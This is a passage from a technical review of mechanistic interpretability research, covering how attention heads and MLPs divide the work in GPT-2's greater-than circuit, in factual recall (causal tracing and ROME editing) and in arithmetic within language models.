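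Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) present a fast method for finding circuits in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*. The method splits each activation into the part that comes from a chosen component and the part that doesn't, and follows both through the model. It can handle MLPs, but they searched only over heads "to be comparable to prior work". For greater-than, they took the heads from the published circuit and left all the MLPs on.

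| What remains active | Probability difference |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.817 |
| Published heads and all MLPs | 0.768 |
| Heads found by the new search and all MLPs | 0.761 |
| Published circuit, with most MLPs ablated | 0.727 |

Both head-only circuits score higher than the circuit that includes the comparison, so choosing an explanation by its faithfulness score would mean choosing a list of heads that copy the start year. Hsu and colleagues warn that the last row isn't directly comparable with their own result, since the original study also tested MLPs and removed most of them. Even so, the head-only circuits' scores depend on a comparison that those circuits don't describe.

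Some later work has described the heads as if they made the comparison. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compare GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it. They summarise the greater-than circuit as year-encoding heads that feed "comparison heads" in layers 9 to 11, and call head 9.1 the comparison head. They conclude that the comparison mechanism has moved to layer 4 in the smaller model, mainly because head 4.1 there has nearly the same attention pattern as 9.1, with an average correlation of 0.945.

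An attention pattern shows only where a head attends, so both heads could simply be copying the start year. The study's measurements fit this explanation better. The largest direct contributions came from head 9.1 and MLPs 9 and 10 in GPT-2 small, and from head 4.1 and MLPs 4 and 5 in DistilGPT-2. The smaller model may therefore have kept a copying head and two MLPs that do the comparison. Patching those two MLPs with values from 01 prompts would test this. Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched only heads in the smaller model and acknowledge that they have not verified the full circuit there.

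Other summaries include the MLPs but simplify what they do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* groups MLPs 8 to 11 in a table as the "Greater-Than Computer" and says they directly boost all years after the start year. That is a fair description of MLPs 9 and 10, but MLP 8 acts mostly through the others and MLP 11 favours the nearer years.

It isn't known whether newer models divide the work in the same way. Xu found that Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE all gave a valid top answer on 99.6% of prompts. But as with IOI, Xu looked only for heads, this time ones that attend from the last position to the start year. The study therefore can't show whether MLPs make the comparison.

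### Does the model understand "greater than"?

After finding the comparison in the MLPs, Hanna and colleagues tested how general it is by trying the circuit on other prompts that call for a larger number. They ablated everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained.

| Prompt | Performance the circuit recovers |
|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
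| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | 67.8% |

For the number sequence, adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised the figure to 90.3%. So the circuit generalizes to other sentences and to numbers that aren't dates.

The greater-than circuit also activates when it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model uses the same circuit and predicts a number above 32, when the answer should be below 32. The same thing happens with years BC, which should count down. Patching parts of the circuit on these prompts improves the model's predictions. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", where a larger number would be correct, the model uses different components and repeats 32.

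The circuit accounts for these errors as well as the model's successes, which supports it as an explanation. The errors also suggest that the model doesn't choose which comparison to make based on the sentence's meaning. To find the model's default behaviour, Hanna and colleagues gave it random lists of four-digit numbers from the same century, where any ending is possible. After short lists, it mostly produced a number larger than the last, again using the greater-than circuit. This tendency disappeared as the lists approached 20 numbers. The model may therefore produce increasing numbers unless something in the prompt stops it.

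How the MLPs represent the start year is another open question. When Hanna and colleagues plotted the input to MLP 8 in two dimensions, the prompts lay along a curve in order of their start years. The outputs of the relevant heads had the same ordering, and much of it was already present in the token embeddings. Removing those two dimensions from the model's activations had little effect on performance, even though neurons with thresholds could naturally use such a layout.

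They also tried a more thorough intervention, erasing from the heads' outputs everything about the start year that a linear classifier could extract. The probability difference fell 17 points, from 81.7% to 64.7%, compared with a drop of 118 points when they disabled the whole circuit. Either the MLPs can use information about the year that a linear classifier can't extract, or enough of it reaches them by other routes. Either way, the neat ordering in the plots isn't enough to explain how the comparison works.

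The MLPs might also be retrieving memorised answers. The task has only 97 start years, and an MLP could store which end years should follow each one without representing that 33 is larger than 32. The threshold neurons in the invented example could be described as a compact lookup table. Hanna and colleagues place the real mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. It applies to dates, prices and lists, but the model can't reverse it to compute "less than".

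This uncertainty matters less for how heads and MLPs divide the work. The MLPs turn a copied 32 into a preference for 33 and above, whether they look up the valid years or compute them.

### What automated searches recover

Automated methods have since repeated the search many times, because greater-than became a standard test. *IBCircuit* (2026), one such method, uses both greater-than and IOI for comparison with earlier work. Unlike the IOI circuit, the published greater-than circuit includes MLPs that researchers had tested individually, so finding them can count in a search's favor.

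The first of these automated searches was ACDC. Optimising the probability difference, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 are among the 262 connections in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, so the search recovered about a quarter of that circuit's connections. They include a path from MLP0 through heads in the middle layers to the late MLPs, and Conmy and colleagues count this as recovering all five types of component in the circuit.

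The reference circuit is still partly a matter of judgement. The heads' queries depend on many early components, and including all the connections from those components would have more than doubled the circuit's size, so Conmy and colleagues included only the ones from early MLPs. On 100 prompts, the reference circuit scored 72%, compared with 84% for the full model.

Both searches treat an MLP as a single unit. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues search at several levels at once. They give each attention block, head, MLP and neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, and compute its output as

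$$h = m\, h_{\text{normal}} + (1 - m)\, h_{\text{corrupted}}$$

where the corrupted value comes from a 01 prompt. Training adjusts the masks to keep the model's answers intact while setting as many masks as possible to zero. If a whole MLP gets a mask of zero, all its neurons go with it.

For greater-than in GPT-2 small, the method kept nine heads, the four late MLPs that Hanna and colleagues had found (8, 9, 10 and 11), and two of the early MLPs from their appendix (0 and 1). It kept only about 9% of all MLP neurons, but the circuit still preferred valid years on 99.2% of prompts. The scoring ignores years within 10 of the start year, so this figure doesn't test the exact cutoff. The late MLPs therefore seem to need only a small share of their neurons for this task, which agrees with the patching results for MLP 10.

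Haider and colleagues compared their method with three others. Two that remove connections kept all 12 MLPs, although an MLP counted as kept if even one useful connection to it survived. The third, DiscoGP, removed two MLPs, 10 and 11, and its circuit got only 61.5% of prompts right. A low score would be expected if these MLPs do much of the comparing. But DiscoGP also replaces what it removes with zeros instead of values from 01 prompts, so the missing MLPs may not be the only reason for its poor result.

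The method found a similar arrangement in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. It kept heads in only four layers, between 23 and 28. The MLPs it kept were in layers 0 to 9 and 30 to 45. So early MLPs process the tokens, heads in the middle move information to the last position, and late MLPs produce the answer. The method kept all 25 heads in each of the four layers, so it doesn't show which of them carry the year.

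*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) divides the MLPs of GPT-2 small into 9,208 units derived from their output weights and ranks the units by their importance for greater-than. A language model labelled some of the top units based on ordinary text that strongly activated them. It labelled one unit in layer 8 "quantity", based on phrases such as "estimated that only 1 larva", and labelled units in layer 6 "measure/unit" and "punctuation/function". If the labels are right, at least some of the units the circuit uses are not specific to years. A later section covers an analysis of the same task with transcoders.

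Node pruning also allows a comparison that the original studies don't, because Haider and colleagues applied the same search to IOI:

| | Greater-than | IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Heads kept | 9 of 144 | 34 of 144 |
| MLPs kept | 0, 1, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 0, 1, 5, 6, 8, 11 |
| MLP neurons kept | 3,366 (9%) | 9,735 (26%) |
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 95.8% |

The well-known IOI circuit contains only attention heads, but when the search could also choose MLP neurons, it kept almost three times as many for IOI as for greater-than. Haider and colleagues overstate this result when they describe IOI as "dominated by MLP-based computation", since their circuit also has 34 heads and the number of neurons in a circuit doesn't show what they do. Many of the neurons may only put names into a form that heads can use, which could take more neurons than doing the same for two-digit years because there are more names. Even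 so, the two tasks differ much less in their use of MLPs than the original circuits suggest. Part of the apparent contrast arose because only the original greater-than search could have returned an MLP.

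## Factual recall, where MLPs were studied first

Researchers had found that MLPs were decisive in factual recall before they found the same for greater-than. In February 2022, nine months before the IOI circuit was published, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced factual recall to MLP layers. Unlike the name in IOI, the answer to "The Space Needle is in downtown" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has to get "Seattle" from its weights. MLPs were a natural place to look because they hold most of the weights in the model's layers.

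The idea that MLPs store information is older still. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that researchers had written a lot about attention and little about MLPs. They proposed treating each neuron as a memory, with its input direction as a key that matches certain text and its output direction as the value stored under that key.

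"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (Geva et al., 2021) sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly about wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", and in the upper layers they were more about meaning, such as text about television shows. The paper also examined each neuron's value, the vector the neuron adds to the layer's output when it activates. In the upper layers, the token that a value promoted most matched the next word of the neuron's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance, but in the first ten layers there was almost no agreement. The patterns show what activates a neuron, but not whether the model uses it to recall a fact.

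### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues tested the role of MLPs by intervening on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. For the Space Needle it works like this:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
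3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at one token position and let the model continue from there. The amount by which the probability of "Seattle" recovers is the indirect effect of that activation.

The noise can destroy the answer almost completely. In an example that Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, it reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1% in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues averaged over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, many of them with less confidence:

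| What they restored in the noisy run | Average probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.5% |
| Attention outputs at the subject's last token | about 10% |
| MLP outputs at the subject's last token | 15.0% |
| Attention outputs at the prompt's last token | 16.5% |
| *Original run, without noise* | 27.0% |

The MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered about 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention there. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, but the effect at the end of the subject's name was new.

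A further experiment isolated the MLPs' role at that token. Meng and colleagues restored the whole residual stream there, but froze the later MLPs at their noisy outputs. Restoring the stream then still helped in higher layers, but no longer in the lowest ones. Freezing attention instead did not have this effect. So the MLPs in between must have added something the model needed.

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs take in a subject and output facts about it, and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt. But the decisive token isn't always the last one in the subject's name. For "Windows Media Player", the model retrieved the manufacturer at the token "Windows".

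### Ten layers at a time

Restoring a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues widened the intervention until the effect became visible, and each MLP or attention result in the table covers ten neighbouring layers. Wang and colleagues met the same difficulty with the later MLPs in IOI but did not pursue it.

The wider window makes the location less certain. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares restoring several MLPs together with restoring them one at a time and adding up the effects. Restoring them together typically produced a peak effect at least 20% higher, and the peak from single layers was fairly weak. The paper concludes that windows tend to amplify weak localization.

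One possible reason is that the gains in probability from restoring layers separately don't sum to the gain from restoring them together. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.1%, and restoring each of ten layers would raise its logit by 1. Restoring any one layer raises the probability to about 0.3%, so the ten separate gains total less than 2 percentage points. Restoring all ten together raises it to about 96%. Layers tested one at a time therefore look irrelevant, and testing them together can make many small contributions spread across layers look like one strong site.

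The layer that causal tracing identifies can also change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports tracing the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with one prompt, and to layers 12 and 20 with two others. Causal tracing therefore gives better evidence that MLPs matter at the subject than that any particular layer does.

### Does editing confirm the location?

Meng and colleagues also tried to confirm the location by changing facts there. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats an MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they took the key $k_*$ that the model computes at the subject's last token, and searched for a value $v_*$ that makes it answer "Paris". They then changed the matrix to

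$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from keys computed on Wikipedia text, keeps the changes to other memories small.

In 7,500 such edits of GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 100.0% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, it still gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Editing attention weights worked less well. After an attention edit to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model repeated the new fact on the original prompt but still placed the tower in Paris on others. The attention edit used ordinary fine-tuning instead of ROME, so the editing method may explain part of the difference.

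Hase and colleagues questioned whether successful edits are evidence of where a fact is stored. If tracing identifies the layer that stores a fact, editing should work best at that layer. They measured the correlation between tracing results and editing success at each layer for 652 facts in GPT-J. It was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in that model, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

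ROME's average success score was also above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Such high scores leave little variation for tracing to predict, but they got similar results with other measures of success, such as paraphrases. They also tried four other editing problems, including erasing a fact and making the model give the right answer despite the noise. The problem with the noise matches causal tracing most closely, but even there tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

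This objection weakens the evidence from editing more than the evidence from tracing. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where a representation contains information about the fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights will alter the answer. Neel Nanda similarly suggests, in a discussion under Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues' *Fact Finding* (2023), that ROME inserts a louder fact that drowns out the old one. In that case, an MLP can be a good place to insert "Paris" even if "Seattle" came from somewhere else.

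Tracing and editing agree in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares them in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between their results across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. In both models, two other methods of locating the fact, one of which knocks out MLPs, closely agreed with causal tracing. So a mismatch with editing doesn't by itself mean that tracing found the wrong place.

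### The heads that extract the answer

Restoring attention at the end of the prompt had recovered more of the answer than restoring MLPs at the subject, but Meng and colleagues thought the attention heads there were copying what the MLPs had retrieved. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined this step in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 facts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

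"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" first blocked attention from the last position to chosen words, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple", the subject is "Beats Music". Blocking attention to the subject reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, mostly in earlier layers. Information about the relation, such as ownership, therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

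Geva and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Across many subjects, they measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs at this position cut it by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

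This supports Meng and colleagues' claim that MLPs add facts at the subject, but indicates that much of this happens in earlier layers. The 88% may overstate the MLPs' specific role in recall, because the window starts at the first layer and so includes MLP0, which is important in general.

The MLPs had added many facts about the subject, and the model still had to pick one. Geva and colleagues looked for layers whose output at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token:

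| Component | Queries where at least one layer's top token was the answer |
|---|---|
| Attention | 68.2% |
| Attention, blocked from reading the subject | 30.2% |
| MLPs | 31.3% |

When attention produced the answer, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the heads were not just passing on the subject's top token. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's weights linked a token of the subject directly to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL. The figures are approximate because Geva and colleagues identified the links using token embeddings, while the heads actually receive the richer vectors that earlier layers have built. Still, they suggest that heads store some facts themselves.

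The first account of factual recall, by Meng and colleagues, treated attention heads as only carrying information from the MLPs to the output. They had measured attention too, but chose to pursue their MLP result. The IOI circuit analysis by Wang and colleagues instead neglected MLPs, treating them as only passing information between heads. Later work on recall kept Meng and colleagues' focus. Hase and colleagues traced only MLP layers, citing the earlier evidence for their role, so their comparison couldn't show whether heads held any of the facts.

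### Trying to read the lookup

Knowing that MLPs look up facts still leaves the question of how. Nanda and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to answer it neuron by neuron in Pythia 2.8B, a model with 32 layers. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The circuit had three stages:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the parts of the name together at its last token.
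2. MLPs 2 to 6 turn the name into a representation of the athlete's sport.
3. A small number of heads in the middle and late layers move the sport to the end of the prompt.

For two-token names, the second stage could be reduced to the five MLPs followed by a linear readout. This smaller model gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

The MLPs have to do something nonlinear. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that says nothing about a Michael Duncan or a Tim Jordan. A linear function $f$ of the two parts of a name would always satisfy

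$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If $f$ is the score for basketball and both real players score high, at least one of the invented players must score high too. A neuron that activates only when it receives both "Michael" and "Jordan" could avoid this.

The third post of the series, by the same Google DeepMind team, tests whether such neurons exist. The simplest hypothesis is that each neuron detects combinations of names and directly outputs everything the model knows about the person. Three results contradicted it. Cutting the connections between the five MLPs hurt performance, so the layers build on one another. Nine facts about Michael Jordan mostly depended on different neurons. The neurons that output the sport largely received information about the combined name from earlier MLPs, instead of combining the two parts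 themselves.

A second hypothesis was that the first few MLPs scramble each name into a distinctive code, which later MLPs use to look up the sport. If the early MLPs did this without using stored facts, a classifier should be unable to predict the sport until the lookup began. Instead, its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The MLPs did break up much of the linear structure of the names, as scrambling would, so the team thought the hypothesis might be partly right but could not settle the question.

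They did find one fairly interpretable neuron, in layer 5, that was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also activated on unrelated text, such as "External" in "External links".

Nanda and colleagues think the attempt fell short partly because of superposition and partly because of the task. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett plays baseball. A model that memorises such pairs has no general rule to apply, so there may be no meaningful intermediate steps to find. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a "multi-token embedding", a lookup table for whole names, and studying how later layers use their output. This extends the guess about MLP0 in IOI from single tokens to longer names. Nanda later called the results "fairly negative" and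 suggested other approaches, such as transcoders.

The heads in the same circuit were much easier to describe. Nanda and colleagues identified one, head 20 in layer 16, whose output map distinguished the three sports well enough to serve as the readout in the small model. They also note that such heads extract an athlete's sport even if the prompt asks about something else, so other components must help select the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) likewise describes recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up.

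### Recall in other models

Some recent work supports the original division of labour. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes how models learn to memorise sequences. The heads learn to represent which sequence the model is reading, regardless of position, and the MLPs turn this into the features needed to predict the next token. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct MLPs that store chosen facts, rather than decoding trained MLPs. This shows that MLPs can store facts, though trained models may store them differently.

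*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer can use either an MLP or attention heads to select the fact a prompt asks for. It can average the subject and the relation with attention and then use an MLP to select the answer, or it can use one head for each relation and no MLP.

Trained models seem to differ in where they store facts, too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports intervening on both attention and MLPs in several families of models. Early MLPs played a key role in the GPT-based models, as earlier studies had found, but recall in models based on Alibaba's Qwen depended more on attention than on MLPs. A search that covered only MLPs because of the GPT results would miss much of how the Qwen models recall facts.

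## Addition and counting

The analysis of the greater-than circuit attributed the comparison of numbers to MLPs, but it covered only one task in one small model. Addition is a good test of whether that result was an exception, because the answer to "25 + 7 =" depends on both numbers and isn't in the prompt, so the model can't produce it by copying.

### Where the sum first appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced the four basic operations, mainly in GPT-J. They used questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and treated every attention layer and every MLP layer as a candidate at every token position. They patched each layer's output from one question into the run for another with different numbers. If the first question's answer is $r$ and the second's is $r'$, the indirect effect of the layer is

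$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

where $P$ is a probability before the patch and $P^*$ the same probability after it. Suppose the patch raises $r$ from 1% to 3% and lowers $r'$ from 60% to 40%. The two terms are then 2 and 0.5, and the effect is 1.25. This measure gives a lot of weight to small changes in unlikely answers, but Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with log probabilities.

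The effect was strong at the first MLP on the number tokens. On the last token, it was strong at attention in layers 11 to 18 and at MLPs around layer 20. The routing view would predict this pattern, but a high score doesn't show whether a layer contains the two original numbers or their sum.

To separate these, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a layer that carries the numbers should still change the model's output, because the run then mixes two different questions, but patching a layer that carries only the sum should have no effect, since the sum is 32 in both. The attention layers had much the same effect as before, with a peak at layer 13, but the effect of the late MLPs fell sharply. The MLPs with the strongest effect were in layers 19 and 20 when the answers differed, and in layers 14 to 18 when they matched. MLPs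 at around layer 19 therefore seem to add the result of the calculation to the residual stream.

The same MLPs also seem to develop as a model learns to calculate. Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on questions with three numbers, which raised its accuracy to about 40%. During this training, a region of strong effect emerged in the middle and late MLPs at the last token.

### Neurons as rules

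In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analyzed arithmetic down to the level of single MLP neurons, mainly in Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. They first patched individual heads and whole MLPs on prompts such as "226 - 68 =". Most MLPs mattered, but very few heads did. Three heads helped with all four operations. Head 16.21 attended to the first number, head 2.2 to the operator and head 15.13 to the second number. Cutting off earlier attention to those positions made no difference, so each head seems to carry only information about the token it attends to.

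Six heads and all the MLPs were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20 heads. These circuits had an average faithfulness of 0.96. Every MLP was running, as in the tests of head-only circuits, but Nikankin and colleagues counted the MLPs as part of the circuit and then examined their neurons. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness in the second half of the model.

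That score is only a stand-in for accuracy. It is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, rescaled so that the full model scores 1 and a fully ablated model scores 0. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has the highest logit, 20, the ratio is 0.95 before rescaling, even though the model gets the sum wrong.

Most of the important neurons follow simple rules about numbers. Some respond when one of the numbers or the answer falls in a certain range. Others respond to numbers with a certain remainder, such as even numbers, or a certain digit pattern, such as a 6 in the tens place. A few respond when the two numbers are equal, which in subtraction means the answer is 0. Neurons that respond to the answer often raise the logits of matching answers directly, while those that respond to only one of the numbers often write information for later layers.

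Nikankin and colleagues list four of the neurons for addition. The sum 42 + 222 = 264 fits at least one rule of each:

| Neuron | Rule | Why the sum fits | Numbers it favours most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10226, layer 16 | First number is from 0 to 50 | 42 | No clear pattern |
| 1463, layer 17 | A number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 | 42 and 222 | Mostly numbers ending in 2 |
| 9208, layer 31 | Answer is from 240 to 270 | 264 | 250 to 259 |
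| 2919, layer 31 | Answer ends in 64 | 264 | Numbers ending in 63 or 64 |

If the last two rules worked perfectly, they would be enough, since 264 is the only number from 240 to 270 that ends in 64. But neuron 9208 most strongly promotes the 250s, and neuron 2919 also promotes 263. Other neurons, such as one that responds to even answers, have to break the tie. The remainders would also help, because if both numbers leave remainder 2 when divided by 5, their sum leaves remainder 4, which fits 264 but not 263. Neuron 1463 doesn't promote such answers itself, so a later layer would have to do so. In the greater-than MLPs, too, no single neuron made the whole comparison, but the sum of many did.

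Ablation supports the idea that the model uses these rules. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. In Pythia 6.9B, zeroing 25 neurons per layer whose rules matched a problem brought accuracy close to zero, while zeroing randomly chosen important neurons reduced accuracy much less.

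The rules are a rough description, though. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, but a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a rule's problems to qualify. They also wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons. The rules don't explain the model's mistakes very well either. On average, problems the model got wrong matched more rule neurons than problems it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

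This study is also relevant to the guess that MLP0 works as an extension of the embedding. Only about 1% of the neurons in MLP0 had to stay on. One of these responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100 and a third to numbers ending in 8. No important head moves information between the numbers before MLP0 runs, so Nikankin and colleagues could study its response to single tokens. Here MLP0 appears to add numerical properties to each token, which later neurons can use in their rules.

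### Waves and clocks

Other researchers describe the same kind of calculation with waves. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on addition until it got 99.7% of new problems right. Given "Put together 15 and 93", the model's logits for the possible answers $n$ look roughly like a sum of waves that all peak at the right answer $s$:

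$$\text{logit}(n) \approx \sum_T c_T \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(n - s)}{T}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the period of each wave and $c_T$ is its strength. A wave with period 10 peaks at 8, 18, 28 and so on, including 108, so it picks out the last digit. A wave with period 2 picks out the even numbers. A wave with a period of several hundred has one broad peak, which gives the rough size of the answer. The short waves distinguish 108 from 107, and the long ones distinguish it from 98 and 118.

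Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short waves (periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of attention, MLPs or both, and measured accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the MLPs' long waves, the model typically got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without attention's short waves, it was off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly works out its last digit. If so, attention does part of the arithmetic, contrary to the routing view.

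The experiment doesn't quite establish this. With the short waves removed from attention, the model still got 78% of answers right. Removing them from the MLPs as well reduced this to 27%, so the MLPs also supply much of the last-digit information. The filter also acts on everything that attention writes. If some heads only carry the last digits of 15 and 93 to the end of the prompt along the filtered directions, the filter will remove those digits before any MLP can add them.

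Some of the wave structure exists before any head or MLP runs, because GPT-2's token embeddings for numbers already contain waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on addition from scratch, it reached 54% accuracy, but it reached 100% when they used the pretrained model's embeddings and kept them frozen.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine these waves with a straight line to make a helix. In their account, models represent a number $a$ by its size and its position on several circles:

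$$\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as on a clock. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees. This is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

The clock suggests why addition would need an MLP. Finding the cosine of a combined angle requires multiplication:

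$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Heads with fixed attention patterns can bring both sets of coordinates to the last token and add them, but they can't multiply one by the other. A nonlinear layer can approximate the products.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the account on GPT-J. Twenty of its 448 heads produced 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the twenty carry the two numbers to the last token. Five later ones take the sum from earlier MLPs and write it to the output. The remaining four do some of both and are the only ones that might help with the addition itself. MLPs 14 to 18 turn the two numbers into a representation of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. These results agree well with those of Stolfo and colleagues, who used a different method on the same model and also saw a change at layer 19.

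The evidence is stronger for the representation than for the calculation. Replacing the model's activations with an ideal helix restored most of the right answer's logit, and 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the multiplication inside the MLPs, and say they don't know the exact mechanism.

The five late heads suggest one way to reconcile the clock with Zhou and colleagues' results. The heads' outputs contain the sum, including its last digit, but MLPs computed that sum earlier. An attention layer in GPT-2 XL could likewise appear to compute last digits while only passing on what earlier MLPs had computed. Nobody seems to have checked this in the fine-tuned model.

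Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a related split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer, while another looks up the last digit of 6 + 9. An answer in the low 90s that ends in 5 has to be 95. Both paths run through features that stand in for the MLPs, which seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues on the last digit. But the method held attention patterns fixed, so it was much better suited to finding calculations in MLPs than in attention.

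In all of these accounts, MLPs are essential to addition. The accounts differ on whether attention helps calculate the last digit, and on whether the MLPs' neurons are best described as separate rules or as parts of a wave.

### Adding months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) addresses both disagreements by studying how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Models also represent months on a circle of 12, but Llama does not find the answer by moving halfway round it, although it could have.

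Feucht and colleagues located the addition by training a search for directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. The search succeeds if swapping the activations along those directions between two prompts changes the answer as though only the month had changed. Just before the MLP in layer 18, it succeeded almost every time. Just after, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and the search could instead find directions that carry the answer. The same happened with weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. This is unusually direct evidence of an MLP's role, because only the MLP lies between the two measurements.

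They then patched activations between tasks. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". In the other direction, patching from the August question into a sum produced 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, yet patching often revealed the correct intermediate sum, 30. Many of its errors therefore come from converting a correct sum back to a month.

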